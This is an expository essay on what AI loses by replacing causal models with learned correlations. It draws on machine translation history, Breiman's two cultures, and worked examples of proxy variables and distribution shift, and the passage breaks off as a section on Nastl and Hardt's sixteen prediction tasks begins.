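# Replacing Causal Models with Correlations in AI: The Costs for Transparency, Accuracy and Trustworthiness

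## Explicit models and learned correlations: the background

A predictive model takes known facts about a case and returns a guess about something unknown, such as tomorrow's weather, the French translation of an English sentence, or whether a borrower will repay. Its builder can write an explicit model of how the outcome comes about, as astronomers do when they compute an eclipse from the laws of motion. Or the builder can collect many past cases and let an algorithm find patterns that go along with the outcome, without explaining why they do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) spent several decades mostly on explicit models. From the 1990s they turned to learned patterns, and nearly every AI system in wide use today, from spam filters to chatbots, relies on them. Critics hold that this shift created problems that remain unsolved. The systems often predict well, but people struggle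 to find the reasons for a decision, and returning to explicit models would probably make predictions less accurate.

### Observing and intervening

A predictor is a function f that takes the known facts x and returns a guess f(x) at the outcome y. It need not represent what causes y. People judge it by its error on cases not used to build it.

Besides correlations, a causal model contains variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly causes, and equations that give each variable's value from the variables with arrows into it, plus some chance variation. Loftus (2024), arguing in *Position* for more causal modelling in machine learning, defines an intervention as erasing the arrows into a variable, setting the variable to a chosen value, and carrying the new value along the arrows out of it.

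Take a household barometer. Let W stand for the arrival of a low-pressure weather system, B for the barometer's reading in hectopascals, and R for rain. Arrows run from W to B and from W to R, and none runs between B and R. Some invented but plausible numbers complete the model. W arrives on one day in four; B is 1015 − 20W, give or take a hectopascal; rain falls with probability 0.8 if W has arrived and 0.1 if it has not. Someone who sees the needle at 995 can infer the weather system and should expect rain with a probability of about 0.8. Someone who opens the case and pushes the needle to 995 has learned nothing about the sky. For that person the chance of rain is the ordinary average, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. The usual notation keeps the two situations apart by writing "do" for a value set from outside:

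P(R | B = 995) ≈ 0.8, but P(R | do(B = 995)) = 0.275

A correlational learner is an algorithm that uses any variable that improves prediction, whether or not that variable is a cause. It would use the needle, which is sensible for forecasting, but it cannot tell from the forecasts alone how the needle and rain are connected. As Loftus points out, a function of X may predict Y equally well whether X produces Y, Y produces X, or something else produces both. The builder of a causal model has to choose one of these explanations, so the model can be wrong in more ways than a predictor can.

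The commitment is useful when circumstances change. If the barometer is carried 170 metres up a hill, its reading drops by about 20 hectopascals, and the learned rule forecasts rain under a clear sky. Someone with the causal model can draw a second arrow into B, from height, and correct for it. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

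A model is parametric if its builder fixes its form before seeing the data and then estimates a few numbers, like the 1015 and the 20 above. It is transparent if a person can read and check the whole calculation, and opaque if the calculation is too large or complicated for that. A mechanistic model is a causal model whose equations describe the process itself, such as the flow of air.

### Machine translation, from grammar to counted words

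In *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, the sharpest statement of the critics' complaint, the computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2019) writes that early AI researchers hoped to discover the principles behind vision or language and build machines on them, much as space engineers build on physics. For translation, this meant writing elaborate rules by hand to match the grammatical and semantic patterns of one language to those of another. Such rules are an explicit model of language. It is less clear that they are a causal model, since a grammar describes well-formed sentences more than it describes how a speaker arrives at them, but Cristianini counts the search for mechanisms behind a skill as causal thinking.

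The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed the statistical alternative in 1949, but researchers soon dropped it on theoretical grounds. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM thought that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By then, the Canadian parliament's proceedings, which the law requires in both English and French, could supply the text, and the group extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences from them.

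Their method treats any English sentence S as a possible source of a given French sentence T and looks for the most probable one. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S | T) = P(S) × P(T | S) / P(T)

and since P(T) is the same for every candidate, the program only has to maximise the product on top. The factor P(S) measures how likely the words are as English, which the group estimated by counting adjacent pairs of words. The factor P(T | S) measures how likely the English is to give rise to the French. It rests on the probability of each French word as a translation of each English word, on how many French words an English word tends to yield, and on where in the sentence they land.

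The algorithm was given no dictionary, so it started by treating every French word as an equally probable translation of every English word. It then calculated how probable each possible matching of words was in the sentence pairs, revised the translation probabilities accordingly, and repeated the process. In one experiment it estimated about 81 million probabilities from 40,000 pairs of sentences. It matched "not" with *pas* or *ne*, and most often with two French words together, as French grammar requires, although no one had entered that rule.

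A translation model trained on parliamentary debates gave *bravo* a probability of 0.992 as the French translation of "hear", and gave *entendre*, the ordinary French verb, 0.005. English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where their French-speaking colleagues shout "Bravo!". These probabilities describe the debates correctly but would be useless to someone translating a doctor's notes, where that correlation does not hold.

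The first translations were poor by ordinary standards. Brown and colleagues translated 73 new sentences using an English vocabulary of 1,000 words; 5% matched the official version exactly, and they judged 48% to be reasonable. The program worked word by word and could not translate "to go" as a unit into *aller*. Later systems fixed this by storing whole phrases with their translations in phrase tables. Frederick Jelinek, one of the IBM group, captured the mood of the period when he joked that performance went up whenever he fired a linguist. Cristianini (2023) retells the joke in *To understand AI’s problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it*.

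In 2005, the US standards institute, NIST, evaluated machine translation of Arabic and Chinese newswire articles (NIST, 2005). Google entered a system that used statistical models learned from documents and their translations, as Och (2005) explained in *The machines do the translating*. Systran, a long-established translation company, also took part. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, describe the product Systran entered in their own contest a year later as rule-based. NIST used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations.

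| Task (NIST 2005) | Google, statistical | Systran, rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 0.5131 | 0.1079 |
| Chinese to English | 0.3531 | 0.1471 |

The gap is very large, though BLEU may exaggerate it. Koehn and Monz report a suspicion that the measure favours statistical systems, because it rewards matching word sequences and registers overall grammar only indirectly. In their own contest, the organisers supplied training text from the European Parliament, then tested the systems both on further parliamentary text and, without warning, on newspaper-style editorials. Every system except Systran's, which nobody had tuned to parliamentary text, did considerably worse on the editorials. The average BLEU score, here out of 100, fell from 26.63 to 20.37, and human ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved fell from 3.58 to 3.08 out of 5. Two years later Callison-Burch,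 Fordyce and colleagues (2008), in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, paid translators to produce a fresh test set of news stories, partly because statistical systems fit their training text so closely that testing them on more of the same text overstates their quality.

In the mid-2010s neural networks displaced the phrase tables. A neural network passes the sentence through layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights, which do not stand for particular words or rules. Translations became more fluent but harder to correct, because a network has nothing like the IBM tables' entry for "hear", which a person could look up and change. By 2026 large language models, which are networks trained to continue text of every kind, have taken over much of translation. When Khasawneh and Alsharif compared seven platforms on English and Arabic in both directions, language models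 beat the dedicated neural translators, and Google's Gemini had the highest BLEU score. The comparison cannot settle the ranking, since it covers one language pair and uses one imperfect measure. Neither the neural translators nor the language models returned to hand-written grammar.

### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had their own version of the dispute. Leo Breiman worked for thirteen years as a consultant, on problems such as forecasting ozone in Los Angeles, before he joined the statistics department at Berkeley. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns inputs x into an outcome y. Members of what he called the data modelling culture assume a particular mechanism inside the box, usually a simple formula with a few unknown numbers. They estimate those numbers and check whether the formula fits. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture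 treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y well on cases held back for testing. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data modelling culture and thought that this had harmed the field. He argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula apply to nature only if the formula resembles it.

Breiman also held that accuracy and simplicity conflict. His main example compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a series of yes–no questions that ends in a prediction, and anyone can follow it. When he showed one to a group of Colorado judges, they recognised which district was delaying its trials. A random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 such trees, each grown with some randomness. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases and the forest 3.4%. The error rates were 5.9% and 2.9% on breast cancer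 data, and 25.3% and 24.2% on diabetes data, where the forest improved little on the tree. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

The accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies a good deal from one problem to the next, even in Breiman's own figures, and researchers who study risk scores in criminal justice have since called the general trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth. His medical example is ambiguous. For 155 hepatitis patients described by 19 variables, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) wrongly predicted who would survive in 17.4% of cases, and a forest in 12.3%, a difference of about eight patients. Yet a logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7%. That figure is somewhat flattering, because Breiman found the variable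 with the forest's help and on the same patients. Still, about a third of the forest's advantage disappears with a little more care over the simple model. Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician, warned in a reply printed with the article that it is easy to cheat by accident, by putting less effort into the dull old method than into the exciting new one.

To the objection that random forests are impossible to interpret, Breiman replied that the goal is accurate information, and that a model need not be simple to provide it. To find out which inputs mattered, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the held-back patients and counted the extra mistakes the forest made. This is an early example of a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It singled out variables 12 and 17, which were so closely correlated that either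 could stand in for the other. The result is informative about the data, but it does not show whether changing either variable would help a patient.

David Cox, one of the century's leading statisticians, made the most damaging reply. He granted that a purely empirical black box may be the better choice when new cases resemble the old ones, as is likely in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. But much prediction, he wrote, concerns conditions that differ from those behind the data, such as how the variant CJD epidemic will develop in Britain, or what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Without some understanding of the process, such forecasts become more and more tentative. Breiman's theory excludes this problem through its only assumption, that all cases, past and future, come independently from the same unknown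 source.

### "Correlation is enough"

Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, went much further in 2008, announcing "the end of theory". In the passages that Cristianini quotes, Anderson says the scientific method of hypothesis, model and test is nearly obsolete because, with petabytes of data, "correlation is enough" and people can stop looking for models. His evidence was that Google recommends web pages without semantic or causal analysis.

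Ranking pages, however, requires only observation. It shows that correlations are enough for questions like the one about the needle at 995, but not that they can predict what happens to the rain when someone pushes the needle.

Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google made a narrower and better-supported argument in 2009. They argued that speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded where other language tasks had lagged because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, which leaves a huge stock of worked examples "in the wild". Tasks like labelling the parts of speech in a sentence have no such stock and need trained annotators, who are slow, expensive and apt to disagree. They advised using the data that already exist. They also reported that the translation systems of the time relied mostly on large memorised phrase tables, adding a general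 rule only where it worked better than memorising, as with dates and numbers. The NIST scores support their claim, which is about engineering and implies nothing about the future of scientific theory.

### Cristianini's argument: shortcuts and ethical debt

Cristianini, who has himself worked on statistical learning methods, looks back on this history with second thoughts. Every attempt to list the rules of language and vision had failed, so researchers stopped trying and let algorithms imitate the desired behaviour from examples. He calls this a shortcut and sees it as a change in what counts as success. Once the aim is an appropriate action, such as a good book recommendation, the reason for the action no longer matters.

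Replacing causal models with correlations was a shortcut that spared designers the work of understanding a problem, but it required data. Two further shortcuts supplied that data cheaply. Designers used text and images already on the web instead of creating data for the purpose, and they inferred what users wanted from their clicks instead of asking them. Together, these shortcuts made AI affordable.

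Ward Cunningham introduced the term "technical debt" in 1992 for the rework that a hasty software design will require later. Cristianini defines ethical debt as technical debt whose future costs come from ethical problems, including costs that fall on users who had no say in the design. These problems include bias, loss of privacy, manipulation and the loss of explanations. When a system predicts from implicit correlations, users can hardly find out why it decided as it did. It is hard even to imagine how the machine could give an explanation, because the real reasons lie partly in the algorithm and partly in the data. Cristianini insists that these problems follow from the choices that made the technology work, rather than from separate design flaws, which is why they will be expensive to repair.

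To address the loss of reasons, he suggests that lawmakers might mandate "causal (parametric, interpretable) models" in certain domains, even if accuracy suffers. He has in mind consequential decisions for which people are entitled to an explanation. He calls this a political decision and a big change, and doubts that society is ready to make it.

Cristianini concedes that without machine learning, programmers would still be struggling to write rules that tell a cat from a dog or one handwritten letter from another. Decades of well-funded work had failed to produce such rules, and he sees no sign that it would succeed now. In fields where nobody can build an explicit model, requiring one would therefore mean doing without the system. Four years later, with ChatGPT in general use, he repeated the diagnosis and described Jelinek's statistical language models as the ancestors of the new chatbots.

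He writes that explainable models "might be less accurate" and that a trade-off is likely, but he does not say how large the loss of accuracy would be, and the essay contains no measurements. Its argument is historical, and its forecast can only be tested domain by domain.

### Three properties in one bracket

A model can be causal, parametric or interpretable without being all three, although the phrase "causal (parametric, interpretable)" seems to describe a single kind of model. The table applies the definitions above to a logistic regression, a physics-based weather simulator, a rule list learned from data (a short series of if–then statements in which the first match gives the answer), and a deep network (a neural network with many layers).

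| Model | Causal? | Parametric? | Transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No, unless someone adds causal assumptions | Yes | Yes, if it has few inputs |
| Weather simulator | Yes: equations for air, heat and moisture | Yes: fixed equations, some tuned numbers | Each equation is readable; the whole calculation is not |
| Rule list | No | No: the data determine how many rules there are and what they contain | Yes |
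| Deep network | No | Only by the letter: a fixed number of weights, but millions of them | No |

No two rows of the table are the same. The weather simulator is the most thoroughly causal of the four models, but no person could check a full run of it by hand. The rule list is the easiest to read, but its rules may reflect coincidences in the training data. Even a model marked "yes" for transparency can be hard to interpret. Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, agrees with Breiman that a logistic regression with several inputs is not very easy to understand in practice. In the hepatitis data, the regression gave its largest standardised weights to variables 7 and 11, while the forest identified variables 12 and 17 as important. The regression's weights were easy to read but a poor guide to which variables carried the information.

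"Parametric" is the least useful of the three terms for separating explicit models from learned correlations. In a footnote, Cristianini defines nonparametric models as those in which the number and nature of the parameters are not fixed before seeing the data, and he counts most modern machine learning among them. But the IBM translation model, which he cites as a founding success of the correlational approach, had a form that its designers fixed in advance, and each of its 81 million parameters had a plain meaning. It still learned correlations, including one that led it to translate "hear" as *bravo*.

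This matters for his proposal because lawmakers would have to choose which property to require. If they require a model that people can read, a developer can comply with a list of rules that makes no causal claim. Requiring a causal model would instead allow a simulator whose output no affected person could retrace. The two requirements may also reduce accuracy by different amounts. A readable model may still use any helpful correlation, provided it uses only a few, while a causal model must leave out variables that predict the outcome well without causing it.

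### What makes a predictor trustworthy

For the comparisons that follow, a trustworthy predictor must be accurate on familiar cases and keep performing well when conditions change. People must also be able to anticipate its errors, and those affected must be able to contest its decisions. People could not anticipate the IBM translator's errors until someone looked up its entry for "hear". The statistical systems of 2006 performed worse when the text changed from speeches to editorials.

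Transparency helps most with anticipating errors and contesting decisions, while causal knowledge helps most when conditions change. Neither guarantees the other's benefits. For example, if a twelve-line rule list turns down a loan applicant, she can point to the line that is wrong about her case. But the same list may misjudge nearly everyone in the next recession, because its rules are based on what correlated with default when the economy was doing well.

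## Why non-causal variables improve predictions, and when they harm them

A causal model must leave out non-causal variables. This reduces accuracy as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but it can prevent large errors once new cases differ. The size of both effects depends on what the builder failed to measure and on what changes later. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study both effects with an example small enough to work out by hand.

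### A stand-in for an unmeasured cause

The example consists of two equations:

Y = C1 + C2 + e

X = C1 − C2 + u

C1, C2 and the noise terms e and u are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Zuo and Wang leave the variables abstract. As a medical example, let Y be the time a patient takes to recover from an infection, C1 the severity of the infection, C2 the patient's age, and X a blood marker that rises with severity and falls with age. Zero is the average on every scale. Severity and age directly affect recovery time, so they are its causal parents, but nobody can measure severity. The marker affects none of the other variables, so a drug that lowered it would not shorten anyone's illness.

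A predictor that uses only the measured parent, C2, predicts Y = C2. Its error is Y − C2 = C1 + e, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.

A correlational learner would use the marker too. Adding age back to the marker gives X + C2 = C1 + u, which is a noisy measurement of the missing severity. Suppose the predictor adds a fraction b of this quantity to its guess:

guess = C2 + b(X + C2)

Y − guess = (1 − b)C1 − bu + e

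mean squared error = (1 − b)² + b² + 1

The error is smallest at b = 1/2, where the guess is 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X and the error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5. Measuring severity (C1) would reduce the error to 1, the variance of e, so using the marker recovers half of the accuracy lost by not measuring C1. The marker is a proxy, a non-causal variable that carries information about an unmeasured cause.

On its own, the marker X does not help predict Y. Severity shifts X and Y in the same direction, and age shifts them in opposite directions. With these numbers the two effects cancel, so the correlation between X and Y is exactly zero. An analyst who screened the variables one at a time would discard X.

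### When the new patients differ

Now suppose the hospital buys a cheaper analyser, which adds noise of variance d² to the marker. The causal predictor does not use the marker, so its error stays at 2. The combined predictor's error rises to 1.5 + d²/4, because each prediction includes half of the added noise. The two predictors are equally accurate when d² = 2, but when d² = 16 the combined predictor's error is 5.5.

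Suppose instead that the analyser stays the same but a more severe strain of the infection raises the average of C1 by d. The causal predictor has no information about severity, so its predictions are too low by d on average and its error is 2 + d². The combined predictor captures half the rise through the marker, so its error is 1.5 + d²/4. At d = 4, the errors are 18 and 5.5.

| Change in the new population | C2 alone | 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X |
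|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 2 in X | 2 | 2 |
| Noise of variance 16 in X | 2 | 5.5 |
| Average of C1 higher by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Wider spread of C2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The last row covers a hospital where patients' ages vary more. This makes no difference to either predictor, because age has the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome.

The harm in the third row comes from an outdated weight. Refitting the predictor after the change of analyser would reduce the weight on X from 1/2 to 1/18 and give an error of 1.94, still slightly lower than if the marker were ignored. But refitting requires the new patients' recovery times, which do not exist yet when the prediction is made.

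The values that Zuo and Wang plot differ from those above because they fit both predictors to pooled data from 60 simulated environments. They shift the average of C1 in a third of these environments, add noise to C2 in another third, and add noise to X in the rest. Their formula gives X a weight of about 0.46. Over 60 test environments with the same mixture of changes, adding the proxy X to C2 reduces the average error from 3.38 to 2.29. A mixture with more broken analysers and fewer new strains would reverse this result.

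### The worst-case theorem and its conditions

People who recommend causal predictors for changing conditions can point to a theorem. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a set S of measured variables with the property that the distribution of Y, given the values of S, is the same in every population. Let f_S be the predictor that returns the average of Y given S. The theorem holds that f_S has the smallest worst-case error:

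f_S minimises, over all continuous predictors f, the maximum over P of E_P[(Y − f)²]

Here P ranges over every population in which Y depends on S in the same way as before, whatever else has changed.

To prove this, we can take any population in the permitted range and construct a second one with the same values of S and Y, but with the other variables randomly reassigned among the cases. Y still depends on S as before, so the second population is also permitted. The other variables are now pure noise, so a rival predictor that uses them as well as S cannot have a lower error there than f_S, whose error is the same in both populations. Therefore, for every population in which f_S does badly, there is one in which the rival does at least as badly.

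The causal parents of Y can serve as S if the builder has measured all the parents that matter and nothing changes the mechanism by which they produce the outcome. The theorem also assumes that changes to the other variables can be of any strength, and can even break their connection to the outcome completely. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot confirm the assumption that the dependence on S will hold in the next population. They believe that nobody can prove anything useful about unseen populations without some assumption of this kind.

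The example violates the first condition. The equation for recovery time never changes, but the average of Y given age alone is C2 plus the average severity, which changes when the new strain arrives. The theorem therefore doesn't cover C2 here, and the change in severity produces the error of 18. If only the marker can change, C2 qualifies as S. Its error is then 2 whatever happens to the analyser, while the error of the combined predictor has no upper limit.

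The third condition also matters, because if an engineer could guarantee that the analyser never adds noise with a variance above 2, the combined predictor would be at least as good as the causal one in every case the hospital could meet. The theorem's worst case would then be irrelevant.

In a hospital where only average severity varies, the safest predictor gives full weight to X, which has no effect on the outcome, while the causal predictor gives it none. Setting b = 1 gives the guess 2·C2 + X, which misses by e − u. Its error is 2 however much average severity changes.

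Algorithms that search for stable sets of variables also perform poorly here. Zuo and Wang show that when the average of C1 shifts between training environments, no subset of C2 and X keeps a fixed relationship with Y. A method that requires such a subset therefore predicts the overall average for everyone, which in their example is worse than using C2 alone.

If the hospital could measure severity, an ordinary fit to enough data would give the marker a weight of zero, because the marker would add no information about recovery beyond severity and age. The causal and correlational predictors would then be the same. Variables that are effects of the outcome, such as the symptoms of a disease a patient already has, can improve predictions even when all the causes are measured. Suppose the builder knows both parents and also has a symptom equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. Using the symptom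 cuts the error from 1 to 0.5. If a new drug later masks the symptom, leaving only its noise, the error of the old formula rises to 1.75, compared with 1 for a formula that uses only the parents.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also study average rather than worst-case error in a model of this kind, where the strength of the link between outcome and symptom varies between populations. If the link is as likely to be negative as positive, the causal predictor is at least as accurate on average as one fitted to all the variables. If the link usually has the same sign, this is guaranteed only when its strength varies enough. The second case is more realistic, because the link usually has the same sign for most symptoms.

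### Paying for a limited amount of protection

Between the best fit to the old data and protection against changes of any size lie many intermediate predictors. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a way to choose one. Their method needs an additional variable A, the anchor, which records where the training data came from and which nothing else in the model influences. It might state which of two hospitals treated the patient. The method splits the prediction error r = Y − guess into r_A, the part that a linear function of A can predict, and the remainder. It then picks the weights that minimise

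E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²]

With two hospitals, r_A is the average error at each. The user chooses γ, which sets the penalty for erring in different directions at different hospitals. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method reduces to least squares, the standard way to fit a regression. At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between the hospitals. As γ grows without limit, it forces the average errors at the two hospitals to be equal. Under further assumptions, chiefly that the anchor influences the outcome only through the measured inputs, the method then recovers the causal weights.

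For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity above equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables in the training data. γ determines the maximum strength of these shifts, so choosing γ means deciding how large a shift to protect against.

In the running example, if one hospital's analyser reads one unit too high and the other's reads one unit too low, the method minimises 1 + (1 − b)² + (1 + γ)b², which gives the marker a weight of 1/(2 + γ). The table gives the resulting errors when a new analyser reads 0, 2 or 4 units too high.

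| γ | Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 5.50 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1/3 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| No limit (causal) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At γ = 4 the predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to 2 units. When nothing changes, its error is 0.22 higher than that of the best fit, less than half the increase from using the causal predictor. The causal predictor is better only when the shift exceeds about 3.2 units. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their own example, in which the best coefficient for a moderate shift lies between the least-squares value and the causal one.

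If the two hospitals instead differ in how severely ill their patients are, a larger γ moves the weights the other way. The marker's weight becomes (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 5/6 at γ = 4 and approaches 1, its weight in the predictor 2·C2 + X, as γ grows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a similar case, with a shift in an unmeasured variable, where the predictor built on the true causal effect does worse than least squares at every strength of shift. The causal predictor is therefore the most robust one only for some kinds of change.

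Anchor regression requires the user to guess how strong future shifts will be, because the data do not determine γ. It also protects only against the kinds of change that the anchor caused in the past. For example, training on data from two hospitals with identical analysers but different patients gives no protection against a faulty analyser.

### Deciding when to use a proxy

Since the marker helps with one change and hurts with another, Zuo and Wang propose deciding for each new population whether to use it. Their algorithm fits one predictor for every subset of the inputs. From the training environments, it learns how features of the inputs, such as the spread of X and its correlation with C2, relate to each predictor's error. For a new hospital, it computes the same features from the patients' ages and markers and uses them to select a predictor, so it needs no recovery times.

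This lowers the average error in the example to 2.11, from 2.29 when always using the proxy. The gain disappears when the training outcomes are very noisy and there are few environments to learn from. With five environments per kind of shift and much noisier outcomes, the algorithm's error is 2.80, compared with 2.49 when always using the proxy. A more flexible method, which adjusts every weight to the new environment, has an error of 1.81 under the standard settings. It loses this advantage when Zuo and Wang add five or more irrelevant inputs, or when the changes at test time are much stronger than those in training.

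No such method can overcome a limit that Zuo and Wang prove for their example. Suppose the markers at a new hospital vary far more than they used to, with an extra variance of 16. The analyser may have become noisy, or the infections may have become more varied. Both changes produce the same joint distribution of age and marker, so no calculation on these two variables can tell them apart. With the original weights, the combined predictor's error is 5.5 in either case, but the causal predictor's error is 2 if the analyser is noisy and 18 if the infections are more varied. To choose between the predictors, the hospital needs either some recorded outcomes or someone who knows whether the laboratory has changed its equipment.

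That person has causal knowledge of how the proxy gets its value, and therefore of what could make it unreliable. Restricting a predictor to causes requires a different kind of causal knowledge. Builders who keep a non-causal variable for its accuracy still need the first kind, at least for the variables with the largest weights.

### Why a wrong model can beat the true one

All the errors so far assume that the builder has enough data to find the weights exactly. With a limited sample, a model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than the true model, even if nothing changes. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains this with a standard decomposition of the expected error at a given input x. Let f(x) be the true average of Y at x, and g(x) the value that the fitted model returns, which varies with the sample used to fit it:

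E[(Y − g(x))²] = Var(Y) + (E[g(x)] − f(x))² + Var(g(x))

The first term is the variation in Y that remains at a given x, which no model using the same inputs can remove. The second is the square of the bias, which is the systematic error from choosing the wrong form of model. The third measures how much the fitted value would vary between samples. Someone who wants to explain a phenomenon tries to make the bias small, since a biased model misrepresents the theory. For prediction, only the total matters, so some bias is acceptable if it reduces the third term by a larger amount.

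Suppose now that the hospital can measure severity, but that severity has only a small effect on recovery, so that Y = 0.2·C1 + C2 + e. Leaving severity out adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the error as bias, but including it requires estimating one more weight, and any error in that estimate affects every prediction. If all the variables are normally distributed, the expected errors after a least-squares fit are as follows.

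| Patients in the sample | True model (C1 and C2) | Smaller model (C2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.118 | 1.098 |
| 28 | 1.080 | 1.080 |
| 200 | 1.010 | 1.045 |

With fewer than 28 patients, the smaller model predicts better even though it omits a cause; with more than 28, the true model predicts better. The same arithmetic applies to proxies, because each one also adds a weight to estimate. The smaller model's advantage therefore comes from its size, not from using correlations instead of causes.

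Shmueli attributes the gap between explanation and prediction to measurement. A theory relates concepts such as trust or poverty, while a data set contains only imperfect measures of them. Even if the theory is right about the concepts, a model that uses other measures and combines them differently may predict the measured outcome better. A policy of returning to causal models is therefore hard to carry out, because all the variables in the data may be proxies to some degree, including those that represent causes in the theory.

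Shmueli also found that fields which build explanatory models seldom check how well those models predict. She searched 1,072 articles published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. Of the 52 empirical articles that made claims about prediction, only seven included proper predictive modelling or testing. A regression that supports a causal theory is not evidence of predictive accuracy until someone tests it on new cases. Shmueli expects comparing the two kinds of model to help improve theories too, because if a purely predictive model is far more accurate than the best explanatory one, the theory is missing something that researchers could look for.

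### Can causal knowledge ease several trade-offs at once?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, extend the argument from accuracy and robustness to fairness, privacy and explainability. They describe each aim as a demand that the predictor's behaviour stay the same under some change:

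- Fairness requires stability when a protected attribute such as age or sex changes.
- Privacy requires it when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- Robustness requires it when the environment changes.
- Explainability requires predictions to ignore irrelevant changes and to respond to relevant ones in a way that people can understand.

Maximizing accuracy on the original population conflicts with all of these aims, because using any correlation can improve that accuracy, whether or not the correlation is stable. The aims can also conflict with one another. For instance, noise that hides individual records harms predictions most for small groups, whose data were already sparse.

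Binkyte and colleagues argue that these conflicts are worse than they need to be, because the usual remedies act on every correlation at once. A causal diagram lets a developer block one path from age to the prediction and leave another open. They do not claim that this removes every conflict, since some disputes about fairness concern values. For example, people may disagree about whether a decision may take age into account even when age affects the outcome. They also cite a theorem that an agent that copes with enough different environments must have learned a causal model of them.

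To illustrate the argument, Binkyte and colleagues simulated 6,000 hospital patients and predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. In their causal graph, age group affects laboratory results, type of insurance and readmission. Laboratory results and insurance also affect readmission. The hospital's policies affect readmission too, while its equipment leaves an artefact in the patient's images that has no effect on readmission. They count the path from age to readmission through laboratory results as legitimate, and the direct path and the one through insurance as unfair.

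They compared five methods, ordered by how much causal knowledge each requires.

| Method | Inputs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Age, laboratory results, artefact, insurance | Logistic regression |
| Privacy | The same four | Random noise in every input |
| Fairness | Laboratory results, artefact, insurance | Penalty if average predictions differ between age groups |
| Partial causal | Laboratory results, artefact, insurance | Training on six varied hospitals, with extra records that swap in the insurance typical of the other age group |
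| Full causal | Laboratory results, hospital | Selection of inputs from the graph |

The full causal method scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The partial method scored best on robustness, which was measured as the error of the predicted probabilities at a hospital left out of training. The privacy method lost accuracy, yet an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance from the prediction and the laboratory results. The fairness penalty weakened the legitimate path along with the unfair ones, and the model relied more on the artefact.

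The results depend heavily on how the simulation scores each aim, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. Their explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from inputs they had designated as legitimate. The full causal method uses only those inputs, so it gets a perfect score by definition. The fairness score measures how much a prediction changes when insurance changes, and a model's predictions cannot change in this way if insurance is not an input. Privacy means hiding the same variable, so removing insurance improves both scores.

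The full causal method probably predicted more accurately because only it received the hospital as an input. The others had to infer the hospital from the artefact, which records it noisily and indirectly. Dropping age and insurance could hardly improve predictions with thousands of training records, because both variables affect readmission in the simulation and so carry useful information. Binkyte and colleagues reply that a builder would know from the graph to include the hospital. That is fair, although an analyst with no graph might well include it too.

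The full causal method is also not a causal predictor in the sense of the worst-case theorem, because it discards two parents of the outcome on ethical grounds. Discarding a parent leaves the same gap as failing to measure it. If a new hospital served patients with a different mix of insurance, readmissions would change in ways the model could not account for, just as the new strain of infection changed outcomes in ways the predictor based on age alone could not account for. Fairness may justify this loss of robustness, but the simulation did not test for it.

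All the results come from one synthetic model, and Binkyte and colleagues did not test whether the ranking held with other graphs or coefficients. They also gave the full causal method the true graph. A real hospital would have to infer the graph from expert opinion or data, and a wrong arrow could lead it to remove a legitimate input or keep an unfair one. The partial method needs less knowledge because it relies on varied training environments, but if every hospital in the training data shares the same misleading correlation, the method will treat that correlation as stable.

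## Sixteen prediction tasks: do causal variables carry over better to new populations?

The worst-case theorem covers a causal predictor only if its builder has measured all the causes that matter, and the guarantee is valuable only if new populations can differ greatly from old ones. To find out how often real data meet these conditions, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), examined 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, a predictor built on all available variables classified cases from a new population at least as accurately as one built on causes.

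### Sorting the variables

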